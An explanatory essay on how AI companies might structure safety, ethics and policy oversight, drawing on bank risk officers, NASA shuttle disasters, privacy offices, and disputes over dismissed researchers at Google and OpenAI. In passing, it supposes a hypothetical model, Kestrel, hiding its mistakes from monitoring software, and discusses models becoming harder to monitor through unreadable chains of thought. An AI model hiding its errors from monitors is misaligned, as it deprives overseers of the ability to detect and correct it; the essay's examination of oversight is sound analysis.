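The researchers therefore predicted each bank's index from the improvements that other banks of similar size had made between 1998 and 2000, since one bank's change of attitude should not affect what its competitors had done years earlier. Higher predicted scores still went with lower tail risk. This evidence helps but is not decisive, because banks of similar size face similar markets and regulators, which could have influenced their risks in other ways. The result also held in a test that accounted for how a bank's past losses affected its later choices.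 Ellul and Yerramilli believe that changes in banks' appetite for risk play a part, but conclude that they cannot fully explain the result.

They also tried to separate the effects of the risk officer's power from those of the quality of the board's oversight. During the crisis, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with better board oversight, and higher profits relative to assets mainly with higher relative pay for the risk officer. Neither oversight nor pay had a clear relationship with tail risk when the researchers compared each bank with itself over time. An AI company could not tell from this study whether to promote its head of safety or find more expert directors.

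### When the law required risk officers and committees

After the crisis, Congress made some of these arrangements mandatory. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to set up a board risk committee with an independent chair. Banks with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer who reported directly to the chief executive and that committee. This reporting structure is close to what supporters of independence want at AI companies, but it did not give the risk officer a veto.

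*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compares banks that had to make these changes with banks that already met the requirements. Suppose daily swings in share prices fell from 3% to 2% in the first group and from 2.8% to 1.8% in the second (these figures are invented). Both fell by one percentage point, so the comparison would show no effect from the new committees. The method works only if everything else that changed, such as other new banking rules, affected both groups equally. The paper also compares banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it.

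They found that risk fell after the law passed, but not because banks had added committees or risk officers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) summarises a later version of the research, which uses data up to 2018. Across 120 versions of the analysis, the new committee or officer significantly reduced risk in 3%, increased it in 14% and made no significant difference in the other 83%. The evidence about risk officers is weaker than the evidence about committees, because too few banks were close to $50 billion in size to repeat the threshold comparison for officers.

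These results do not necessarily contradict those of Ellul and Yerramilli, who counted some chief credit and compliance officers as risk officers. By that definition, every bank in their sample had a risk officer by 2008, so during the crisis their index compared powerful risk officers with weak ones. The later research tested whether having a risk officer helped. A bank can obey the law by hiring a risk officer but give her few staff and ignore her.

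Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, found a similar difference between banks that chose to set up a risk committee and banks that were legally required to. The banks that were required to did not become less risky. Those that set one up voluntarily had lower tail risk, especially when the committee's members had more expertise in risk, although their share prices were more volatile overall. During the financial crisis, banks with risk committees did no better on these measures than banks without them.

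The researchers also interviewed the chairs of 14 risk committees, who said they actively questioned managers but spent much of their time on tasks that regulators required. Chairs have an obvious reason to describe their committees as active. Some banks may have had good reasons not to want a committee. A small bank that lends mostly to households can often judge its risks from ordinary accounts, which its audit committee already checks. A similar rule for AI might do little for a company that sells one simple translation tool.

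There is less evidence about the reporting line itself. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite research by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, who found that having a risk committee made no difference to how bank shares performed in 2007 and 2008, but that shares did better at banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board. This result supports independence more directly than Ellul and Yerramilli's index does, but it is about shareholder returns, and the best arrangement for shareholders may not be the safest for the public.

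### Risk officers who made banks bolder

Hiring a risk officer may even encourage a bank to take more risk. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell et al., 2017) examines why banks bought many more new and complex derivatives after appointing chief risk officers. (A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate.) One explanation is that risk officers had come to seek the most profit for a given amount of risk, and derivatives seemed to help with that. The other is moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something responsible to feel free to take chances afterwards.

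Moral licensing could happen at an AI company. If Kestrel's developer hired a famous safety researcher, its engineers might feel more comfortable taking the risk of leaving the model connected to the internet, because they trusted her to catch any problem even if she had never seen their training plan.

The finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that strong risk officers reduce tail risk, although banks can use derivatives to hedge as well as to speculate. Ellul and Yerramilli also found that banks with more derivatives trading had stronger risk management. They think riskier banks chose stronger controls, whereas Dobbin and his colleagues think risk officers encouraged the trading.

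Researchers could study these questions at banks because banks have daily share prices and report their bad loans. An AI developer may have no comparable losses to report until a disaster happens, and the victims may be people who never used its product. Bank regulators also have long experience of checking risk officers' work. Even so, banks have no standard rules for many of their risk measures, so copying a bank's organisational structure probably won't be enough to solve an AI company's measurement problems.

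### Challenger, Columbia and NASA's technical authority

NASA's two space shuttle disasters provide clearer evidence about reporting lines. On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped through a seal in one of Challenger's booster rockets, causing the shuttle to break apart 73 seconds after launch and killing its crew of seven. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching because cold weather could stop the seals from working. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it.

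Nobody invited NASA's safety staff to the discussion, the night before the space shuttle Challenger was destroyed in 1986, about whether it was safe to launch. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that safety offices at two NASA centres reported to the organisations whose work they were supposed to check. NASA had also cut the offices' staff. The commission recommended an independent safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator, and NASA created one later that year.

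Supporters of embedding could also cite the Challenger disaster. The engineers who recognised the danger worked on the boosters, and a reviewer from headquarters might not have known enough to worry about the seals. But those engineers could not stop the launch, and their managers were under pressure from an important customer.

On 1 February 2003 Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another crew of seven. A piece of foam had hit its wing during launch. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing taken in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff attended discussions of the damage but were largely passive. NASA had its independent safety office by then, but the shuttle's safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for most of their funding.

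The board recommended an independent technical authority to set engineering requirements for the shuttle programme and decide whether to allow exceptions. NASA headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. A manager who wanted to fly with a part that failed to meet a requirement would therefore need permission from someone with no stake in launching on time.

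NASA gave this authority to its chief engineer in 2005, and he delegated it to specialists. In 2006 the agency began to rely more on engineers and safety staff at its centres. They kept a separate chain of command from project managers and could take a disagreement as far as the administrator.

That summer, the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because they still worried about foam coming off its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. They did not appeal, since the crew could have sheltered in the International Space Station if the shuttle had been damaged. Discovery returned safely, though one safe flight does not prove that Griffin had judged the risk correctly. His advisers' independence did not give them a veto, but it got their objection to him before the launch, and everyone knew that he had made the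 decision.

An AI company could copy NASA's separate funding and its route for appeals. It would have more trouble copying NASA's control over exceptions to requirements, because engineers have settled many requirements for spacecraft and few for AI models. Kestrel's developer could still write some rules. If one had required any model that runs its own code to train offline, the engineers would have needed the technical authority's permission to connect Kestrel to the internet.

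Timing an objection would also be harder at an AI company. A shuttle launch gave everyone an obvious moment to object, whereas a model may already be doing dangerous work inside the company months before its release. NASA's managers were also under great pressure to keep to their schedule, but they did not have to worry that a competitor would take their customers during a three-month delay.

### Privacy officers and privacy paperwork

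Privacy staff are a closer match for ethics staff, because they also try to change commercial software that other people build. The legal scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers regarded as leaders in their field. They found that some had become influential even in the United States, where privacy law was patchy. The most promising arrangement combined a senior privacy officer, who had access to top executives, with privacy staff inside the business units.

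This arrangement combines independence with embedding. If a business unit's managers refuse a change, the privacy staff there can turn to a privacy officer who does not report to those managers. Bamberger and Mulligan also credited outside pressure, including state laws that required companies to disclose data breaches and the Federal Trade Commission's cases against companies that misled customers.

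Ari Waldman, another legal scholar, is much less impressed by corporate privacy offices. According to Ahlawat and colleagues' summary of his research, companies limit privacy staff's contact with product teams. They produce extensive documents and follow procedures, but seldom require a particular result. Waldman argues that privacy staff's work therefore "ends up serving corporate surveillance interests". He describes a form of decoupling, in which staff follow the policy without achieving its purpose.

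Suppose Kestrel keeps a copy of every customer's code. A privacy officer asks the product team for an assessment, and the team writes 40 pages explaining what it stores, why, and who can read it. She checks that every section is complete and approves it. Kestrel still keeps the code for three years. If a privacy engineer had worked on the storage system, he might have made it delete the code after 30 days unless a customer chose otherwise. The team would have needed a much shorter document, and a breach would have exposed much less code.

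Both accounts could be right, since a privacy officer might persuade the chief executive to adopt an excellent policy that an engineer working on storage never reads. Bamberger and Mulligan chose officers with strong reputations, who were more likely than most to have influence and to describe it well. Waldman also spoke to people who designed products, who could tell him whether the officers' ideas had reached them.

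Tools may help to close that gap. Ahlawat and colleagues mention earlier research on security staff who built code-testing software and hoped that engineers would adopt it because it was easy to use. Other companies relied on "champions", enthusiasts inside product teams who tried out new security or privacy practices first. An AI company could build a similar tool that tests a model whenever an engineer changes it. But the research found that many such changes stayed small or did not last, because the staff who introduced them had little power over product teams' decisions.

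Privacy staff have some advantages that AI safety staff lack. They can show a manager which law requires a customer's consent, and after a data breach they can count how many people's records were exposed. Regulators have also investigated enough privacy cases that companies have some idea what to expect. AI developers can seldom show that their safeguards prevented anything, so they may be even more tempted to offer completed forms as proof. If a developer's safety framework requires only a risk assessment, the developer can comply by writing one and releasing the model unchanged.

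## Whether policy and ethics staff restrain the company or speak for it

If a safety tester finds that Kestrel can attack hospitals, the tester can at least point to a threshold in the company's safety framework. Suppose a policy researcher at the same company finds that firms using Kestrel hire 8% fewer junior programmers. The framework has no threshold for lost jobs, and no executive will stop a training run over them. If there is a remedy, it is probably taxes or retraining schemes, so her finding is mostly useful to people outside the company.

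Some of those people are legislators, and her colleague in government relations is lobbying them to vote against a tax on automation. He would like the study to appear after the vote. If both report to the same executive, that executive can delay the study, without lying to anyone, by asking the researcher for another year of data. She can still criticise the company in meetings, but the legislators will vote without seeing her finding.

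### Limits on publishing at OpenAI

Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI for more than six years, until October 2024. He led its policy research and then its AGI Readiness team, which worked on how prepared the company and the world were for increasingly capable AI. He also advised OpenAI's executives and board.

In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage gave several reasons for leaving and declined to rank them. OpenAI had become so prominent, and its staff reviewed publications from so many angles, that he could not publish on every subject he cared about. He thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write several versions of them, but for him they had "become too much". He also wanted to be less biased and more likely to be believed, because, he wrote, people often dismiss warnings about rapid AI progress as hype when they come from someone at an AI company.

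Brundage did not accuse OpenAI of suppressing any particular paper, and he still recommended the company to most people considering a job there. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for artificial general intelligence, and added that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree. He had already told them what he thought the gaps were. This is an odd position for an adviser, because executives can agree with a warning and still not act on it.

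He thought policy research was more likely than safety research to go better outside a company. This makes sense because a safety researcher needs access to unreleased models, while a policy researcher mainly needs outsiders to trust her.

OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team when he left. The economists who had recently been part of it went to work for Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist. Some projects went to the Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI later closed too. The company has since set up a team called Strategic Futures under Dean W. Ball. Its recruits include two men who had campaigned against inequality and corporate power seven years earlier, KQ2 reported. OpenAI is evidently still willing to hire people who have criticised companies like it, but it isn't clear what they will be free to publish.

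Arguments over publishing continued after the economists' move. Tom Cunningham, a researcher on the team, left in September 2025. In a farewell message reported by Wired and cited in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he wrote that the team felt a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Landymore's *Closed Book* notes that four sources told Wired at least two economic researchers had left in frustration at the company's reluctance to publish unwelcome findings. According to Gizmodo, these findings included data on the jobs that AI might replace.

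Wired also reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to staff. He said OpenAI was more than a research institution because it was putting AI into the world, and that it should build solutions as well as raise problems.

Kwon's answer fairly describes what a responsible company owes the public, but it is a poor reason to withhold a finding. The researcher who discovered that Kestrel reduces hiring has no solution to offer, though a legislator or a trade union might think of one if they knew about the problem.

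### The lobbyist and the studies

Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, joined in 2024 with experience in winning political fights for companies. Lapowsky reports in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* that he had helped Airbnb fight local housing rules and had set up Fairshake, a political fund that attacked candidates hostile to cryptocurrency.

In spring 2026 Jasmine Sun reported in The New York Times, citing anonymous sources, that Lehane had killed or sidelined several research projects. Saunders's *AI Politics 13* lists their subjects as AI's effects on the environment, the gender gap among ChatGPT's users, differences between cities and the countryside, how ChatGPT steers people's career choices, and long-run economic forecasts. One source described a rule against releasing anything about a problem until OpenAI had a solution.

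Lehane said on the record that the company wanted to do "applied physics, not theoretical physics". That might be a good reason to drop the economic forecasts, which Saunders concedes are premature for such a young technology, but it is a weaker reason to drop a study of how much electricity and water ChatGPT uses, since that is clearly applied research.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the studies would have found, but they might have helped the company. State legislators were already using utility filings and industry claims to write laws about who should pay for data centres' electricity, and OpenAI's own figures could have been lower than the estimates its critics used.

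OpenAI pays for some research that it does not fully control. According to the company, it brings in outside economists, including Annie Liang of Northwestern University, to lead their own projects part-time. Professors can leave over a publishing dispute more easily than employees can. But they may still need the company's data, and a manager can refuse a data request long before a paper exists.

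Cunningham took another way out. He now works on measuring AI capabilities at METR, which is also one of OpenAI's outside assessors.

### What Anthropic's institute may publish

Anthropic has published several findings that could hurt its sales. In January 2026 it released research on people who had let Claude make personal decisions for them and regretted it. One user had told Claude, "You made me do stupid things." In a separate experiment, junior engineers who used Anthropic's coding tool were not much faster than those who didn't, and they understood the work less well when quizzed.

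Saunders contrasts these papers with the studies that OpenAI reportedly dropped. He also points out that Anthropic has built its brand partly on publishing bad news, so candour may be good for business. Anthropic also isn't candid about everything, since the results of an internal employee survey became public in April through a leak.

The Anthropic Institute, which has housed the company's economists and social researchers since March, has not yet produced a finding that would seriously harm the company's interests. If its economists found that the state laws Anthropic's draft federal bill would have overridden were working well, the people promoting the bill would have strong reason to want publication delayed.

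Jack Clark, who leads the institute, is a co-founder of Anthropic and could probably protect his researchers from a lobbyist. He also has more to lose than most people if the company does badly. The papers published so far show what Anthropic has been willing to allow. A written right to publish would protect the researchers better. For instance, it might let executives hold a paper for 30 days to remove trade secrets, but not cancel it.

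### OpenAI's only ethicist

Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left in summer 2026 after less than a year. The Financial Times reported that she was the company's only dedicated ethicist. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* gave no reason for her departure and warned against assuming that she shared a complaint with the safety leaders who left around the same time.

The size of the job is easier to interpret than the departure. About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to the chair of its safety committee. Other employees may deal with fairness or social harm without calling themselves ethicists, but one person could not have examined more than a few products closely. If she spent two weeks on each review and did nothing else, she would finish about 25 a year and have no time to check whether anyone had acted on them.

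An ethicist who works alone also has nobody to continue her arguments when she leaves. If she had spent six months trying to persuade a product manager to change a feature, her successor would first have to find out about those discussions.

### Meta's chatbot rules

Policy and ethics staff at Meta appear to have had the approval rights that many ethics teams want. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal document, more than 200 pages long, that set out what Meta's chatbots were allowed to say. The rules permitted a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to Reuters, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

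Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Spokesman Andy Stone said the examples were errors that contradicted Meta's policies, and conceded that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently.

Meta did not dispute the wording. If Stone was right that the wording contradicted company policy, then several departments had approved a document that broke the policy they were supposed to uphold. Reuters did not establish how that happened. The ethicist may have objected to the passage and lost, or approved the 200-page document without noticing it. Or the reviewers may have read the passage and thought it acceptable because other parts of the rules forbade more explicit material. The document described its standards as the limits of what was acceptable, not as ideal behaviour.

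Each explanation would call for a different remedy. An ethicist who lost the argument needed more authority, while one who missed the passage needed more time or a shorter document. If everyone read the passage and agreed with it, more authority would not have helped, and the company needed reviewers who thought differently, such as outside specialists in child protection.

Long documents make the second explanation easy to believe. A lawyer reads for legal risk and assumes that the ethicist is thinking about children. The ethicist assumes that the lawyers would have removed anything so obviously dangerous. Both sign, and an engineer who later doubts the rule sees their names and concludes that more qualified people have considered it. The approvals would then do harm by making the engineer less likely to speak up than if nobody had signed.

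### Alex Turner and Google's Pentagon contract

Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to change one of the company's contracts, although he had no formal role in them. When DeepMind's founders sold it to Google in 2014, the agreement ruled out military use of its technology, according to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. Google's 2018 AI principles ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance, but the company removed those promises in February 2025.

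A year later the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Turner thought the law permitted far too much. For example, American agencies can buy people's data from commercial brokers and have an AI system assemble it into profiles.

Turner began with a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had publicly opposed autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed it within a day or two, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). Dean then signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms, but Turner saw no sign that Dean used his position to stop Google's own Pentagon deal.

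Turner also took vacation days to write a 25-page alternative. It would have barred the use of Google's AI in systems that choose and attack targets without appropriate human control over each attack, and in profiling people who were not already under investigation. It would still have allowed missile defence. A review body of seven senior staff would have advised on military contracts, and two of its seats would have been reserved for the cloud business, which sells those contracts.

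The body Turner proposed could have delayed a deal by no more than ten days, and executives could have overruled it. But they would have had to disclose any overruling in a yearly report to all of Google's AI employees. The proposal went further on disclosure than OpenAI's published framework.

On 1 April 2026 Turner sent it directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. One of them referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but told him he would not hear back for months. He wrote to the senior staff again, offering to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions, and got no reply. Google signed with the Pentagon later that month, and Turner heard about it at 11:45 at night in a group chat.

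The policy staff have not given their side in public, and Turner allows that they may have had a legitimate reason. They might have known the talks were almost finished, or thought the Pentagon would never accept such terms. Even so, a short note rejecting the proposal would have required Hassabis to agree or disagree. No evaluation arrived, so he never had to decide. Policy staff can therefore stop an idea without formal authority over it if the chief executive sends it to them and nobody sets a deadline.

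Google and the Pentagon agreed that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts said in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) that this wording placed no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, said Google would have to remove technical safeguards that prevented the government from doing something lawful.

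A Google spokesperson told Business Insider that the company had been receptive to Turner's ideas, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*. This is compatible with his account, because the junior policy staff did like the proposal. Google also says it still opposes using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner replied that these commitments are not binding, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*.

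Turner left on 9 June and announced his resignation on 15 July. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he asked what executives who stay to influence a company from within had achieved if they could not secure one binding term in the clearest case they were likely to meet. He believes Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave. That is a guess, since he infers that Dean made no threat from the contract's lack of binding limits, and Google might have signed despite a threat.

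Dean left in August to found a company. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) did not attribute his departure to the contract, though it noted that several other employees had publicly said they resigned over it. Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) reported that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, resigned in October over Google's military contracts.

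### When companies changed course

Google had given way on a similar question in 2018, after thousands of employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published a set of AI principles, which it weakened in 2025.

The 2026 protest was much smaller. About 600 of nearly 195,000 employees, roughly 0.3%, signed a letter in April. The number of signatures later rose to around a thousand, but some staff had never heard of the letter or the deal. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had made workers more cautious. By May some DeepMind staff were trying to form a union, and one of them told Fortune (2026) that it might help their leaders "grow a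 spine".

OpenAI reopened its own Pentagon agreement. It had signed soon after Anthropic refused, which led to employee protests, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation. Sam Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Bullock thought that, from what OpenAI had published, its terms seemed to include a contractual guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance, which Google's did not. Employees helped to bring about the change, but the public accounts don't attribute it to the policy department, and the boycott also put pressure on executives.

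Google also withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after its entry had advanced. The withdrawal is evidence of ethics staff's influence only if their objections were the reason for it. A company can also leave a contest because it has better uses for its engineers.

The clearest success for policy staff is at OpenAI, where Brundage credits his teams with starting the programme of red teaming by outsiders and driving the first system cards, the reports on risks and tests that accompany a new model. He was describing his own work, so he may have overstated their role. But outsiders came to expect system cards. OpenAI probably wouldn't have needed to explain why it released GPT-4.1 without one if it had never published any.

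These practices also put little business at risk at the time, since a system card might embarrass a company but does not lose it a contract. Anthropic's limits on military use, however, lost it a customer. It refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, even after the Pentagon threatened to label it a risk to the military's supply chain. The Pentagon carried out the threat and ordered its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months, and Anthropic went to court.

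Limits like these resemble the usage rules that policy staff write. In this case, Anthropic kept them under great pressure because its leaders were willing to accept the consequences. Google's leaders signed their contract about two months after Anthropic's refusal, when they could see what the consequences of refusing might be.

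## Whether staff can disagree or consult outsiders without losing their jobs

Alex Turner lost his argument with Google but chose when to leave. In other disputes over safety and ethics, the company ended the employee's job, usually citing its procedures or its rules on confidential information. The employees tended to think the company was punishing them for what they had said.

Safety staff often have good reasons to consult outsiders. Suppose Kestrel's alignment researcher suspects that the model hides its mistakes from the software that monitors it, and the person who knows most about this problem works at a nonprofit. He can't judge her evidence unless she tells him how the model reasons and how the engineers trained it. Outsiders may also notice what everyone at the company has stopped seeing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026)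 argues that testers who see only the finished model could not have caught the danger behind the Hugging Face attack, because that danger arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models.

The company has a real interest in secrecy, though, because a design that halves the cost of training could be worth billions of dollars, and an expert who advises several laboratories might accidentally give it away. The information companies most want to protect can also be relevant to a model's risks, according to a Reuters report that NDTV carried as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. An employee who asks an outsider for advice must therefore decide how much to leave out, and her employer may later disagree with her choice.

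### Google, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 Gebru co-wrote a paper about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It warned about the electricity these models use and the prejudices they absorb from internet text. Google was building such models, and managers told her to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it.

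Gebru asked who had objected and why, and wrote that she would agree on a date to leave if Google would not meet her conditions. She also emailed an internal group for women, criticising the company's treatment of minorities. In early December a vice president replied that Google accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and that parts of that email were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Gebru says she did not resign and that Google fired her.

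Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru had submitted the paper a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He also said it ignored recent research on reducing the harms it described. Members of her team replied that reviewers often approved papers at such short notice. If they were right, the two-week requirement doesn't explain why managers stopped this one. His other complaint might explain it, but reviewers usually ask authors to add missing references rather than withdraw the paper.

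More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest letter. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised that the episode had led some employees to question their place at the company, but he did not call it a dismissal.

Mitchell used a script to search her work messages for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequality and about Gebru's dismissal.

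Both statements could be true. An employee who collects evidence against her employer often breaks company rules by copying files. The employer can then dismiss her for that and defend the decision without discussing her complaint.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI made departing employees promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, worth millions of dollars for some people.

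Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had left that April after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he said he gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company. He later said the equity had made up most of his family's wealth. Few people would give up that much money to criticise a former employer, so the agreements may have kept other criticism from ever becoming public.

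Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take shares back. The company removed the clause and released most former employees from their promises. In July, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, alleging that OpenAI's agreements had also required employees to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make such disclosures.

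In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

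The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to create a process for reporting concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They accepted that employees should protect trade secrets, but wanted any company without an adequate process to promise not to retaliate against employees who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks. OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous hotline and valued rigorous debate.

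The new exit terms did not help people whom OpenAI accused of leaking while they still worked there. In April 2024 it had reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on it. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said in a podcast interview that he had sent a document of safety ideas to three outside researchers after checking it for anything sensitive, and had thought this was normal. He also believed that his memo to the board about weak security had counted against him. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his departure.

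### Three researchers who worked with outsiders

OpenAI had a similar dispute in October 2026, when it dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak studied whether people could monitor models by reading their chain of thought, the notes a model writes to itself as it works through a problem. He was also the main technical contact for METR while it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni, a founding member of the testing organisation Apollo Research, worked on the same kind of monitoring and took part in the investigation. Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI, where she helped lead work on safety cases.

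Before they joined OpenAI, the three and researchers from several companies had started a paper arguing that developers should try to keep chains of thought readable. New designs could make this harder by letting models reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. A Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives a fuller account. In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel that included Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist.

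By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

The METR investigation was causing friction at the same time. Korbak warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access, while OpenAI said that Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help it read the agents' records. Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

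On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". OpenAI started looking for the source, and its investigators called in several employees, including the three researchers. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' messages to him. They found that some of the researchers had set these messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them.

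OpenAI defended the firings in a public statement on 9 October, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, including a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. It denied that the decision was related to raising safety concerns, and said it would remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. The statement did not identify the information or who had received it.

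The researchers say they never leaked anything. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only orally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

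Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting and, by her account, failed to remove it when she asked nearly a year earlier. She says she later opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself had not been a problem, so it is unclear which of Wang's actions OpenAI objected to.

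In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues denied giving The Information its story and said the story had damaged their efforts to reach an agreement between companies. They also mentioned a rumour about a leaked board memo and said nobody at OpenAI had raised the rumour with them. They asked OpenAI to honour its promise to let in outside evaluators, to stop pursuing designs that would make its models harder to monitor while its safety depended on monitoring, and to set clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI replied that it remained committed to outside assessors and agreed that the whole industry needed to keep models monitorable.

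The published evidence does not settle why OpenAI dismissed them. They may have passed on secrets, or they may have used an unapproved app without revealing anything secret. OpenAI may also have used a small breach as an excuse to remove three critics. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. The missing messages make it harder for the researchers to prove that they kept OpenAI's secrets.

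Retaliation would look more likely if OpenAI had kept other employees who used Signal to discuss work with outsiders but had never criticised the company, and its explanation would be easier to believe if it had dismissed them too. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders can't make this comparison.

Colleagues may become more cautious whatever OpenAI's motive was. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Employees who don't know which conversation led to Korbak losing his job may avoid all such conversations, including those OpenAI wants them to have. A short written rule could help if it specified which apps employees may use, which subjects need permission and whom to ask.

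### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

Embedded evaluators could reduce the conflict between safety and secrecy, because these outside experts would work inside the company under agreed confidentiality terms. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to bringing in such evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that evaluators will be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about them and "speak directly to employees". It also concedes that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

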